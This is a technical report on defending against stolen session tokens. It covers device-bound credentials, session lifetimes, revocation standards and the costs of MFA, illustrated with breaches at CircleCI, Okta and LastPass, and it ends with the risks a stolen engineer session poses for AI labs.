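The setting removes the weaker login and recovery methods that undermine keys elsewhere. OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security* explains that users can no longer log in with codes sent by email or text message, or recover an account by email. They need at least two secure login methods and a set of recovery keys. Someone who enters a recovery key has to wait 48 hours before getting back in, which gives the real owner time to react if a thief has found one. But a user who loses all their login methods and recovery keys may lose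 the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't reset it.

Some users must turn the setting on. Trusted Access for Cyber is OpenAI's programme for giving verified security professionals models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. In April, OpenAI said that individual members using its most capable and permissive cyber models would have to turn the setting on from 1 June, but could still use synced passkeys. It later tightened the rule to require hardware-backed passkeys. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave a deadline of 1 September, while the help page for the programme, now called Daybreak, gives existing members until 1 October 2026.

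OpenAI's current rule requires individual members to register at least one physical FIDO2 key. OpenAI uses attestation to check the key's model, and passkeys on a phone or computer or in a password manager don't count. Members may still keep one of those passkeys as their second login method, so the rule guarantees that they own a hardware key but not that they use it at every login. Organisations go through a separate process, and in April they could simply attest that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant authentication.

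Yubico, the key's manufacturer, says the key has a use beyond login. Biometric Update's *Yubico touts proven security protection for OpenAI trusted access program*, which draws on a Yubico press release, presents a tap on the key as a way to ensure that a verified human authorises high-consequence AI actions. OpenAI's pages describe the key as a login method and don't mention a tap before each request to a model. They also explain how to turn on Daybreak for "headless" requests in Codex, which a program can send with nobody at the keyboard.

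Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that a thief can still steal the session unless every request to a model requires the key. CircleCI and BeyondTrust had the same problem, although Forrester calls it unique to OpenAI's case. Requiring a touch of the key for every request would make automated work impossible, so OpenAI relies on shorter sessions to limit the damage. OpenAI does not give the length of those sessions in its announcement or help pages.

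## Device binding, which makes a copied token fail on another machine

Even when a service checks a hardware key at login, it usually then issues a cookie that works for anyone who has it. Device binding ties the session to a private key inside one machine's security chip, and the service regularly requires a new signature from that key. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can't produce the signature, so the session soon stops working there.

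Device binding uses what engineers call proof of possession. The sender must present the token, as with a bearer token, and also sign a fresh value with a private key. The service checks the signature against a public key it recorded earlier. A hardware security key provides this proof once, when its owner touches it at login. A bound session repeats the proof in the background without a touch, so the signature shows which machine holds the session but not who is using the machine or whether that person intended to make the request.

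### Earlier ways to bind a token

Token Binding, a 2018 internet standard, tied cookies to the encrypted connection between a browser and a website. The browser created a key pair for each site and signed a value unique to the connection, and the site accepted the cookie only with a matching signature. Delitz (2025), in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, attributes the standard's failure to how large sites handle encryption. They usually decrypt traffic at a load balancer or a content delivery network, while the application that checks the cookie runs on a server further back. Passing the binding information through these layers proved too difficult.

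On an encrypted connection, normally only the website proves its identity, by presenting a certificate, which is a signed document containing its public key. Mutual TLS requires the user's machine to present a certificate too, and to prove that it has the matching private key. A service can put a fingerprint of the machine's certificate into an OAuth token and reject the token on any connection that doesn't use that certificate. Companies often use mutual TLS between their own servers, and sometimes on laptops they manage, because an administrator can install the certificates. It never caught on for ordinary websites, because users would have to install certificates themselves and choose the right one from a browser prompt.

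DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, is a 2023 standard for OAuth tokens. A program creates a key pair and, with each request, sends a short signed message containing the request's address, the time and a fingerprint of the token. Because the signature is in the web request itself, DPoP doesn't depend on where the encrypted connection ends. FAPI 2.0, a set of security rules used mainly in banking, requires either DPoP or mutual TLS. Elsewhere DPoP has spread slowly, because the service and every program that connects to it must support the standard. DPoP also lets the program decide where to keep its private key, so if a command-line tool saves the key in a file beside the token, an infostealer can take both.

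### Tying a session to a network

A company can also tie a session to a network location, which is simpler but weaker than binding it to a device. Since the 2023 breach, Okta has required its customers' administrators to log in again if their session moves to another network. This rule would probably have hindered the intruder who used a BeyondTrust administrator's session from Malaysia. It might also have stopped CircleCI's intruder, who connected through VPNs and data centres.

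A network address isn't secret, and a thief can often find a plausible one. Malware on a laptop can also relay the thief's traffic through the victim's own connection. Honest users, meanwhile, change networks whenever they leave the office. Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials making stolen cookies useless*, argues that addresses, locations and device fingerprints are useful but unreliable signals that are easy to change. A strict address check will annoy employees who travel, and a loose one will let a careful thief through. The check is still worth having where nothing stronger is available, because it works in every browser and many thieves are careless.

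### How Device Bound Session Credentials work

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a protocol that adds proof of possession to browser cookies. Google announced a prototype in April 2024 and developed the standard with Microsoft's help. The draft, W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), keeps the cookie but lets the service give it a life of only a few minutes. The browser has to sign a challenge to renew it:

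1. The engineer logs in. In its reply, the service includes a header that asks the browser to register a key and lists the signature algorithms it accepts.
2. The browser has the machine's security chip create a key pair for this session. On Windows the chip is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and on a Mac it is the Secure Enclave. Nobody can export the private key from the chip.
3. The browser sends the public key to the service's registration address, in a message signed with the private key.
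4. The service records the public key with the session and replaces the login cookie with a short-lived one. It also tells the browser which pages the cookie covers and where to renew it.
5. When the cookie expires, the browser holds back the engineer's next request and asks for a new cookie, giving the session's identifier.
6. The service answers with a random challenge.
7. The chip signs the challenge, and the browser returns the signature.
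8. The service checks the signature against the recorded public key. If they match, it issues a new cookie and the browser sends the waiting request. If they don't, the service refuses to renew the cookie.

The engineer notices none of this except an occasional delay. The browser doesn't sign every request because that would be slow and overload the security chip, which other programs also use. In a trace published in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* (Helme), one renewal took more than a second. Between renewals the cookie is an ordinary bearer token, so most of a website's existing code can check it as before.

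W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, criticized this compromise. It disliked having the browser start each renewal, and predicted that a design tailored to Google's early partners would be hard to adapt later. Arnar Birgisson of Google replied, in the discussion under *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), that a large company may run one login system for many applications with different owners, and couldn't rewrite them all. That point seems decisive for now, given that Token Binding failed because it was too hard to deploy.

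### A cookie stolen at 10:00

Suppose the service's cookie expires after ten minutes, as in the example in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (Rubery), Google's guide for web developers. The engineer works all morning while an infostealer runs on her laptop.

| Time | On the engineer's laptop | On the thief's computer |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | She logs in, and the chip creates the session's key | |
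| 09:56 | The chip signs a challenge, and the browser gets a cookie valid until 10:06 | |
| 10:00 | The infostealer copies the cookie | |
| 10:01 | She keeps working | The thief loads the cookie and enters her account |
| 10:06 | The chip signs another challenge, and the browser gets a new cookie | The copied cookie expires |
| 10:07 | She keeps working | The thief requests a new cookie, can't sign the challenge, and gets nothing |

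The thief has six minutes of access in this example and could have at most ten. The service must keep its own record of when each cookie expires and enforce that limit, because the expiry time attached to a cookie is an instruction to the browser that a thief can ignore.

A thief with an automated program may need only a few minutes. The attacker who stole an Nx contributor's GitHub token used it within 74 seconds. If the thief creates a personal access token at 10:02, that token will still work after the cookie expires. The infostealer could also copy the new cookie at 10:06, and every later one, which would give the thief almost continuous access from another machine.

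That access ends within minutes of someone removing the malware. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* points out that an ordinary stolen cookie continues to work after antivirus software has cleaned the computer. Binding also damages the trade in stolen logs, since a bound cookie is useless to someone who buys it a day after it was copied.

DBSC would have been particularly effective against the Okta support breach. The intruder had only the cookies in the HAR files, and no malware on the administrators' computers to supply new ones. At BeyondTrust, the intruder used a cookie within 30 minutes of the upload, and a ten-minute cookie would probably have expired by then. A HAR file might also have captured a signed challenge, but a service that accepts each challenge only once would have rejected its reuse.

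### Which browsers and companies use it

Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* announced that Google had begun releasing DBSC to Windows users in Chrome 145. Google opened it to the public in Chrome 146 in April 2026. On 28 May it became generally available in Chrome on Windows for personal Google accounts and those of companies that use Google Workspace. Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) says that the feature is on by default and that administrators can't turn it off. They can see in their audit logs when Google binds a session.

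Google started adding Mac support in Chrome 147, whose stable version dates from 7 April 2026, according to Google's *Chrome 147* (2026), but not every Mac has it. Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, found that his own Mac was in a control group in Google's trial. Its copy of Chrome recognised a website's request to register a key but had no working service to create one. Chrome gave no warning of this, and Helme could find out only by reading a list of internal settings. When Delitz checked on 3 October 2026, Google's requirements for Workspace accounts still specified Windows.

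Microsoft lists DBSC in version 147 of its Edge browser, which shares most of its code with Chrome. Delitz reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has taken a negative position on the standard, and that Apple has not announced support in Safari.

A supported browser protects a session only if the website also uses DBSC. Google uses it for its own accounts. Okta took part in the trials and has built a separate feature that ties its single sign-on session to a computer's hardware. Okta's release notes list the feature as early access for Macs and Windows computers joined to Okta.

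Developer platforms have been slower to adopt DBSC, and GitHub does not appear to have announced support. Report URI, Helme's company, which collects security reports from browsers, offers it to 10% of users. Adoption may soon become easier because Microsoft has added DBSC to ASP.NET Core, a widely used framework for building websites.

### Token protection in Microsoft Entra

When an employee registers a computer with Entra, Microsoft's identity provider for companies, the computer receives a primary refresh token, which lets applications sign in without asking for the password each time. Entra ties this token to a secret on the computer, and Microsoft describes the token as useless without that secret. An administrator can turn on token protection, a rule that makes Entra reject sign-in tokens that aren't tied to such a secret.

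Token protection mainly covers applications installed on a device, such as Outlook or Teams, rather than websites. It became generally available on Windows first, then on Macs, iPhones and iPads in August 2026, according to Entra Diff's *Token Protection* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. On Macs, it covers the code editor Visual Studio Code, among other applications, according to Entra Diff's *Token Protection Deployment Guide* (2026).

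Browser support is still in preview and covers only five websites, including the Azure portal, where engineers manage resources in Microsoft's cloud. Engineers must use Edge or Chrome, and the company must manage any Mac they use. Sign-in then goes through a separate program on the computer. Microsoft warns that enforcing the rule blocks other websites that use the same Azure interface, including Power BI and Azure OpenAI Studio. An AI company that depended on those sites would have to exempt some employees or delay enforcement.

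The rule also applies only to certain operating systems, so a thief might try to avoid it by pretending to use Linux. Microsoft advises companies to add further rules to close this gap. Without them, token protection blocks stolen tokens only when they arrive from a device that reports a Windows or Apple operating system.

| System | What it binds | Where it works in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DBSC for Google accounts | Google's login cookies | Chrome on Windows with a TPM, by default |
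| DBSC on other websites | Cookies of sites that have added it | Chrome and Edge on Windows; Macs gradually |
| Entra token protection | Sign-in tokens of installed applications | Windows, Macs, iPhones and iPads; a preview for five websites |
| Okta's device-bound single sign-on | Okta's login session | Early access on Macs and Windows computers joined to Okta |

### Google's evidence

Google says DBSC works but has published no figures. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that Google saw a "significant reduction in session theft" among protected sessions after an early version went into use. They don't say how large the reduction was, how many sessions the trial included or how Google recognised a theft.

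The claim is believable because the protocol is designed to have this effect. But even if fewer protected sessions are stolen, thefts overall may not have fallen, since thieves could have turned to people with older computers or other browsers. In 2024 Google expected only about half of Chrome's desktop users to have suitable hardware. The control group on Macs should allow a fair comparison if Google publishes the results.

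Infostealers evidently still collect Google's cookies, since the logs behind Okta's count of stolen tokens appeared two months after Google turned on DBSC by default. But Okta did not test whether the cookies worked on another computer, so its count doesn't show whether DBSC prevents their reuse.

### Sessions that stay unbound

If a website hasn't added DBSC, its cookies remain bearer tokens even in the newest version of Chrome. If a website has added it, its cookies are still bearer tokens when the visitor uses Firefox or a computer without a suitable chip. The standard's designers accepted this so that websites could adopt DBSC without locking anyone out.

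Falling back to ordinary cookies can also hide mistakes. Report URI first stored each session's public key with the rest of the session's data. After a login, the engineer's first page request and the browser's registration message reached the server at almost the same time. Sometimes the code handling the page overwrote the new key with an old copy of the data. The server then found no key, treated the browser as one that didn't support DBSC, and accepted the cookie alone. Helme's logs still showed that registration had succeeded. A company should therefore test the protection by copying a cookie to another machine and checking that it fails.

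Other mistakes lock out legitimate users. While the browser is renewing a cookie, requests it has already sent still contain the old one. Report URI treated these requests as theft and logged people out at random. The fault rarely appeared on developers' own computers, where renewal took a few milliseconds. The company now accepts the previous cookie until its original expiry time, so a thief can't use it any longer than that. Problems like these may explain some of the slow adoption, since a platform with millions of users can't risk logging them out at random.

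Single sign-on creates a larger gap. An engineer's identity provider may give her a bound cookie while the build service gives her an ordinary one. If a thief copied both, the bound cookie would soon stop working and the thief could no longer use it to open more applications, but could keep using the build service until its cookie expired.

Registering a separate key for the build service would not fully solve the problem, because identity providers usually don't ask for a password when the user is already logged in. Malware with brief access to the laptop could use that login to start a new session at the build service, register a key that the thief controls, and send the key elsewhere. W3C's draft therefore describes a way for both sites to share one key. The build service asks the browser to register the key that already protects the session at the identity provider, and accepts no other.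 The malware can't export that key, so the new session stays on the engineer's laptop. In April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues listed this as still under development.

Even basic registration can fail after single sign-on. At Report URI, users who logged in through SAML arrived from another website, so Chrome withheld the session cookie from the registration request. The server rejected the request, and Chrome did not try again. Helme fixed this by offering registration only when the user opened the next page. A company that tested DBSC only with password logins could easily miss this fault. Its engineers would probably be among those left unprotected, because they log in through single sign-on.

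### Malware that arrives before the login

DBSC depends on the computer being clean when the browser registers the key. Malware that can interfere with the browser at that moment can register a different key, stored either outside the security chip or on a machine the thief controls. The service would then treat the thief's machine as the legitimate one until the session ended.

The service can't reliably detect this because it can't check that the key came from a genuine chip. To protect privacy, DBSC shares nothing about the device except the session's public key. Users who log in again before removing the malware therefore risk giving the thief a new session. Google is working on letting a company bind sessions to a key it already trusts, such as a certificate it installed when it issued the laptop, so that malware that arrived later couldn't substitute its own key.

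### Tokens that are not browser cookies

An engineer's laptop also contains tokens for command-line tools, keys for cloud accounts and SSH keys. DBSC protects none of these because the standard can bind only cookies. The malicious extension at GitHub collected such credentials, so DBSC would have done little against it. DPoP or mutual TLS could protect some of the tokens if the services accepted it and the tools kept their private keys in the security chip. Until then, a company that secures its engineers' browsers may still leave equally useful credentials in files on the same laptops.

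Device binding on a laptop also doesn't protect tokens held by other companies, such as the one Context.ai held for a Vercel employee. LastPass, which makes a password manager, had a similar problem in June 2026. An intruder took OAuth tokens from Klue, a market research platform connected to LastPass's Salesforce system, and used them to read LastPass's customer data. TechRadar's *LastPass confirms data breach after hacker compromises supply chain* reports that the data probably included names, addresses and support case information. To make the copied tokens fail on another machine, Salesforce would have needed to tie each one to a key on Klue's servers, and an intruder who controlled those servers might still have used the key.

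### The LastPass engineer's home computer

Misuse on the original laptop is the hardest limit to overcome, because the thief acts through the machine that holds the key. W3C's draft explicitly excludes this threat from DBSC's goals. The security chip doesn't release the private key, but any program running as the user can probably use the chip to sign with it.

An earlier breach at LastPass shows how much an intruder can gain from one engineer's computer. In 2022 an intruder took encrypted credentials, but the keys to decrypt them were in the password vaults of four senior employees. The intruder got into the home computer of one of these employees through a known flaw in third-party media software and installed a keylogger, which records what a person types.

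TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineers home computer* quotes LastPass as saying that the malware captured the engineer's master password after the engineer had passed multi-factor authentication. *Password manager provider fined* (2025), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, adds that the intruder bypassed this check with a "trusted device cookie", which a service uses to recognise a computer where the user has already passed the check. The intruder opened the vault and later took personal data about 1,631,410 British customers.

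If the intruder copied the trusted device cookie to another computer, this step was token replay, and device binding could have blocked it. But the intruder could instead have used the captured password to open the vault on the engineer's own computer. Binding could not have prevented that, because every request would have come from the computer that held the key.

Keeping the company's vault off home computers would have helped more. The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 (*Penalty Notice*, 2025), partly because the company let senior employees open their work vaults on personal devices. The ICO also criticised the company for letting them link their work and personal vaults, so that one master password opened both. DBSC can't enforce a rule about which computers may log in, because it doesn't identify the computer. Entra and Okta can, because a company registers its machines with them first.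 Company laptops get malware too, as CircleCI's did, so such a rule works best with restrictions on the software engineers can run.

Google acknowledges that DBSC doesn't stop malware on the user's machine, but argues that forcing thieves to act there makes them easier to detect. The argument is strong for criminals who infect thousands of computers, copy the cookies and leave. They would have to keep malware running on every machine and work through each victim's browser, which is slower and riskier than selling a file of cookies. The argument is weaker for an intruder who wants one particular company and is willing to wait. CircleCI's antivirus software, for example, missed the malware on its engineer's laptop.

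Binding may also tempt companies to let sessions last longer. Okta's *Device-Bound Single Sign-On* says that its bound session continues through screen locks until the user signs out of the device or an administrator ends the session. This is convenient and safe enough against a copied cookie, but it gives malware on the laptop more time to use the session.

### What binding would have changed at CircleCI

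None of these systems was available to CircleCI's engineer in December 2022. If CircleCI's single sign-on had used DBSC, the result would have depended on how the intruder used the malware. A cookie that expired after ten minutes, stolen on 16 December, would have been useless by the 19th, when the intruder first explored CircleCI's systems. An intruder with only that cookie would have had to generate a production access token within minutes of the theft.

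But malware that stayed active could have sent the intruder each new cookie, and any one of them could have been used to generate a production token from another machine. CircleCI would also have had to tie production tokens to the engineer's laptop, for example with mutual TLS and a key in the laptop's security chip, so that they wouldn't work on other machines. The intruder would then have had to work through the laptop, which was possible but would have taken more effort and left more evidence there.

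The internal tool that issued production tokens would also have needed protection. If it gave the engineer an ordinary cookie after single sign-on, the intruder could have copied that cookie instead. If the engineer logged in again after the infection on the 16th, the malware could have tried to register the intruder's own key.

The engineer almost certainly used a Mac, and a Mac user in the same position in December 2026 might still have no protection, depending on the company's identity provider. Google Workspace's published requirements for device binding cover only Windows. Okta's feature would protect the login session if the company had joined the early access programme and enrolled the laptop. Entra would protect many installed applications, but in the browser it would protect only a few of Microsoft's own websites. The cookie for an internal tool that generates production tokens would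 therefore probably still work on the intruder's computer.

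## Short sessions, repeated checks and revocation

A stolen cookie that isn't tied to one machine works until it expires or someone cancels it. A company can shorten that time by ending sessions sooner, making engineers log in more often, and cancelling sessions when it suspects a theft. How much this helps depends largely on what the thief can obtain while the cookie still works.

### Four time limits

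An idle timeout ends a session after a period without activity, such as 15 minutes. It protects a laptop left open in a café, but it does little against a thief with a copied cookie, because any request resets the timer. The engineer's own requests keep the session alive while she works, and at night the thief can keep it alive with a script that loads a page every ten minutes.

The absolute lifetime ends a session a fixed time after login, however busy the session is. Only a new login resets it.

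A refresh token may last much longer than the session. Flanagan (2024) points out in *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0* that a thief with only an access token soon loses access, while a thief who also has the refresh token can keep obtaining new ones. To limit this, the service can replace the refresh token each time a program uses it, so that the engineer and the thief can't both keep using their copies. If the thief uses it first, the engineer's tool stops working, which at least gives her a reason to investigate.

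Any credential created during the session, such as a personal access token or a cloud key, expires on the schedule its issuer sets, if it expires at all.

NIST, the American government's standards institute, set limits for the idle timeout and the absolute lifetime in the final text of SP 800-63B-4, its 2025 guideline on logins. The limits in NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* depend on the strength of the login:

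| Level | What the login requires | Absolute lifetime | Idle timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL2 | Two different factors | At most 24 hours (recommended) | At most 1 hour (recommended) |
| AAL3 | Two factors, including a phishing-resistant key that nobody can copy out of its hardware | At most 12 hours (required) | At most 15 minutes (recommended) |

The AAL2 limits used to be stricter. The earlier text, which appears in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, required a new login every 12 hours and after 30 minutes of inactivity.

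NIST's *Session Management* explains that repeated logins confirm that the user is still present and hasn't walked away without logging out. NIST did not design these limits mainly to stop session theft, so relaxing them while theft is common is less odd than it may seem. A limit of 12 or 24 hours is reasonable for checking that the user is present, but it is much too long to stop a thief who uses a token within minutes.

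Single sign-on can also defeat a short limit. Suppose the build service ends its sessions after an hour, but the identity provider's session lasts all day. When the build service's cookie expires, anyone with the identity provider's cookie can get a new session without logging in. The identity provider's sign-on message can include the time of the last real login, and NIST makes the application responsible for deciding whether that was recent enough. If the build service doesn't check, its one-hour limit has almost no effect on a thief who has the identity provider's cookie.

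### How long one theft lasts

Suppose malware copies a session token once and then disappears. If the session has R hours left, and the longest-lived credential the thief can obtain through it works for D hours, the thief has access for at most R + D hours. The thief gets the full R + D by obtaining the credential just before the session ends.

For example, an engineer starts a 12-hour session at 09:00 and an infostealer copies her cookie at 13:00, so R is 8 hours. If the thief can create a personal access token that works for 90 days, the window is 90 days and 8 hours. With one-hour sessions, the window would still be up to 90 days and 1 hour. But if every credential created in the session expired within an hour, one-hour sessions would cut the window from 9 hours to at most 2.

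Companies should therefore limit these credentials before making engineers log in more often. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour. It also advises that a user's refresh token expire by the time the user must log in again, and suggests single-use or very short-lived tokens for high-risk applications. Services also need to prevent anyone from using a short-lived token to create a longer-lived one, or a thief could keep access indefinitely.

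While the malware stays on the laptop, each new login gives the thief a new token. If the infection lasts M days, the thief can have access for up to M days plus one full session plus D. Shorter sessions then help mainly after someone removes the malware.

### CircleCI's dates

The table applies this to CircleCI's breach, leaving out derived credentials for now. It assumes that the malware copied a cookie on 16 December, right after a login. The last column also assumes that the malware copied every later cookie and that the engineer logged in on the 19th and the 22nd.

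| Session length | When the first cookie expires | Would it work on 19 or 22 December? | If the malware kept copying new cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 January | Yes, on both days | Access until CircleCI closed the account on 4 January |
| 12 hours | By midday on 17 December | No | Access on both days, for up to 12 hours after each login |
| 1 hour | By 01:00 on 17 December | No | Access on both days, for up to an hour after each login |

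CircleCI first recorded the intruder in its systems on the 19th, three days after the infection. With a 12-hour session limit, a cookie stolen on the day of infection would have expired by then, so the intruder would have needed a newer one. CircleCI has not published the actual length of its sessions.

The three-day gap is weaker evidence for short sessions than it looks, because 16 December 2022 was a Friday and the 19th was a Monday. The engineer may well have logged in again on Monday morning, giving active malware a fresh cookie on the day the intruder first appeared. The dates fit that explanation as well as they fit an old cookie from a long session. An intruder who knew the cookie would expire within hours could also have acted on the Friday.

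Short sessions could have made it harder to reach the databases, but they would not have reduced the damage afterwards. An intruder who copied the databases during a one-hour session would have left with the same derived credentials (long-lived AWS keys) as one who had 30 days.

Shorter sessions might have stopped only some of the attacks that followed the Okta support breach. The intruder used BeyondTrust's cookie within 30 minutes of its upload to Okta, so even a one-hour limit might have been too long. The intruder attacked Cloudflare on 18 October, the day after Okta disabled the stolen service account. A 12-hour limit might have prevented that attack, depending on when the session began. Logging out before uploading the HAR file would have worked faster than any time limit because the cookie would already have been invalid when Okta received it, provided that logging out ended the session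 on the server and didn't just delete the browser's copy.

### Cancelling a session early

A company that suspects a theft can revoke the session instead of waiting for it to expire. This is simple if the service looks up every session in a database, because it can delete the record so that the next request fails. Signed tokens are harder to cancel, since a server may check only the signature and the expiry time. Galluzzo and Regenscheid warn that it may be technically impossible in such systems to cut off all of one user's access tokens at once. They recommend combining short-lived access tokens with refresh tokens that the service can refuse. Once the service refuses the refresh token, a thief loses access when the current access token expires, usually within an hour.

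If an administrator logs the engineer out at the identity provider, her session at the build service continues, because the two services keep separate records and the sign-on message doesn't connect them.

In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains OpenID Connect, approved final standards that address this gap. The Shared Signals Framework lets services send each other security messages, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages about sessions. One of them, described by Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, is called session-revoked. An identity provider could use it like this:

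1. The build service subscribes to the identity provider's messages.
2. The identity provider notices requests from two distant regions within minutes, and ends the engineer's session.
3. It sends the build service a signed message that identifies the session, or the engineer and her laptop. The message can include the reason.
4. The build service checks the signature, finds its own matching sessions and ends them.

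The build service can receive messages as they are sent or collect them at intervals. If it collects them at intervals, the thief keeps access until the next collection. Other CAEP messages report that a laptop no longer meets the company's security rules, or that someone has registered a new hardware key. The new-key message would help against a thief who uses a stolen session to add one.

A product can support CAEP without supporting session revocation. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft from July 2026, requires only one of three uses: revoking sessions, reporting changed credentials, or reporting changes in a device's compliance. A company should therefore test each important application by ending a session at the identity provider and checking whether the application's session ends too.

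The OpenID Foundation names Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters, and *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) adds Google and several smaller companies. Neither list includes CircleCI, GitHub or Vercel, though the lists may be incomplete.

Revocation also can't begin until a person or an automatic check detects the theft. CircleCI's intruder copied the data a week before a customer raised the first alarm, so ending every session within seconds of that alarm would have been too late. An automatic check on the intruder's VPN and data-centre addresses might have prevented the copying if it had triggered revocation on the 19th.

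Ending a session also doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens someone created in it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say that after a suspected theft, services must reject access tokens and refresh tokens associated with the suspect login until the user logs in again. To apply that rule to personal access tokens, a service would have to record which session each one was created in.

### Production access for one task

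After its breach, CircleCI planned to make employees' permissions more temporary, but its incident report doesn't describe how.

A company can give engineers no production access by default. Suppose an engineer needs to repair a fault at 14:00. She requests access to one database and names the fault. The system checks that the fault is assigned to her and issues a token that can only read that database and expires at 15:00. If the repair takes longer, she has to ask again.

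A thief who steals her cookie overnight then has to request production access. If the system approves requests automatically, the thief may still succeed, because the same single sign-on cookie probably opens the bug tracker, where the thief can find a bug to cite in the request. The request does leave a record that someone might question. Requiring a touch of her hardware key or a colleague's approval would be a stronger obstacle.

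The restriction to one database may matter more than the one-hour limit, because a program can copy a lot of data in an hour. A token that could read only one database should not have let CircleCI's intruder copy several databases and take encryption keys. Malware that waited for a genuine request would also get much less from each token it copied.

Temporary access also slows down legitimate work. An engineer repairing a failed service at 03:00 may not find anyone to approve her request, so a company needs an emergency route that skips approval. Using that route should trigger an alarm, because an intruder will look for it.

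### What repeated logins cost

No public study appears to have measured how many session thefts shorter sessions prevent. Researchers have measured how much logins burden users, but mostly without varying how often people had to log in.

Frequent logins were already a burden a decade ago. For *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (2014), Sasse, Steves and colleagues asked 23 employees of an American government organisation to record every authentication over 24 hours. The employees recorded an average of 23 each, according to SecureIDNews' *NIST studies authentication events*. The count is rough, since one participant included unlocking his car and others left out showing a badge to a guard.

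*DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) studied nine months of Duo logins at the University of California, Irvine. Duo sends an approval prompt to the user's phone. Excluding the slowest 5%, users took an average of 7.8 seconds to respond. At that rate, eight logins a day would take an engineer about a minute, plus the time to enter a password.

Failed logins are probably a bigger nuisance. Prapty and Tsudik found that 4.35% of logins failed because the user did not complete the Duo step. At that rate, an engineer who logs in eight times a day would have a failed login about every three days, and a company with 1,000 such engineers would have roughly 350 failed logins a day. Nearly all the participants were students, so the rate might differ for engineers who log in every hour.

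A more serious problem is that users may learn to approve every prompt. An attacker who has a user's password can trigger a prompt on the user's phone and hope the user approves it without thinking. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* (2024) analyses 15,000 such attacks recorded by Cisco's Duo. Users accepted 5% of the fraudulent prompts, and most of those who accepted had received five or fewer. Attacks in the US peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people were logging in and would expect a prompt.

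Hourly logins would make a prompt seem normal at any time of day. Someone who expects one prompt each morning has a good reason to question another at 11:00, which someone who gets eight a day lacks. The Cisco data do not prove that hourly logins would lead to more mistakes, because they include no comparison between users who receive many genuine prompts and users who receive few.

*Implementing Number Matching*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends number matching as a partial remedy for organisations that can't yet use phishing-resistant logins. The user has to type a number from the login screen into their phone, so a careless tap is no longer enough to approve a login.

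This makes logging in harder for everyone. *Quantifying costs of enhanced security in multifactor authentication* (Hastings, Moore and colleagues, 2025) examined a university that replaced simple approval with number matching in 2022. The failure rate for app logins rose from 10.2% to 17.9%, and the average time before a user tried again after a failure rose from about 35 minutes to 81. Not all of that time was lost work, since some people presumably did other things before trying again. Text-message logins, which the university hadn't changed, also failed more often, but that increase almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for people logging in from phones.

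Hardware keys avoid the problem of remote prompts, so engineers who have them can log in more often with less risk. But engineers who have to touch the key very often could start doing it out of habit, which malware on the laptop could exploit.

Experts disagree about how often users should have to log in. Okta's *Change the authentication frequency* recommends shorter sessions and multi-factor authentication at every sign-in, and rates the effect on users as moderate. NIST warns that constant authentication requests encourage workarounds, such as storing the PIN that is supposed to show the user is present. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for scientific computing services, reports that users, operators and security experts disagree about the best lifetimes.

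Device binding avoids much of this dispute, because a laptop can renew a bound cookie every few minutes without involving the engineer. NIST allows longer sessions when a service uses device binding, though it still requires them to end eventually. Flanagan notes that CAEP could also justify longer token lifetimes, with services checking again only after a warning. This seems riskier, since an undetected theft produces no warning.

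Engineers with production access seem better off logging in with a hardware key once or twice a day, with silent renewal every few minutes and a touch for each production token, than logging in every hour. Short lifetimes are still worth the extra logins for internal websites and command-line tools that can't bind their tokens, because expiry may be the only thing that stops someone using a stolen copy nobody has noticed.

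## What one engineer's session could reach at an AI lab

Frontier AI companies depend on laptops, single sign-on and developer platforms, much as CircleCI and GitHub do. A thief with one engineer's stolen session could look for model weights, source code, unpublished research methods, signing keys, or credentials for cloud and build systems. How much the thief could get depends on where the company keeps each of these and who needs it for daily work.

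A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy of the weights avoids that cost and can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. RAND estimates that the computing would cost less than a cent per thousand words.

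The large size of model weights makes them easier to protect. RAND estimated that the largest models of 2024 were terabytes in size, so a company can keep the files in a few guarded places and watch for large transfers. Most employees never need to copy the files, because they can use the model through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. An ordinary engineer's stolen session may therefore give an attacker no access to the weights.

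Research methods are harder to confine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so a lab's unpublished methods could save a competitor years of work. Researchers keep these methods in code on their laptops, in documents, in chat messages and in their heads, and can pass some of them on in a few lines of code or a short conversation.

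An engineer's single sign-on session commonly gives access to the code store, the internal wiki and the chat system, so it is much more useful for stealing methods than model weights. The intruder who breached Cloudflare in November 2023 had this kind of access and used it to search the wiki and package 76 code repositories for download.

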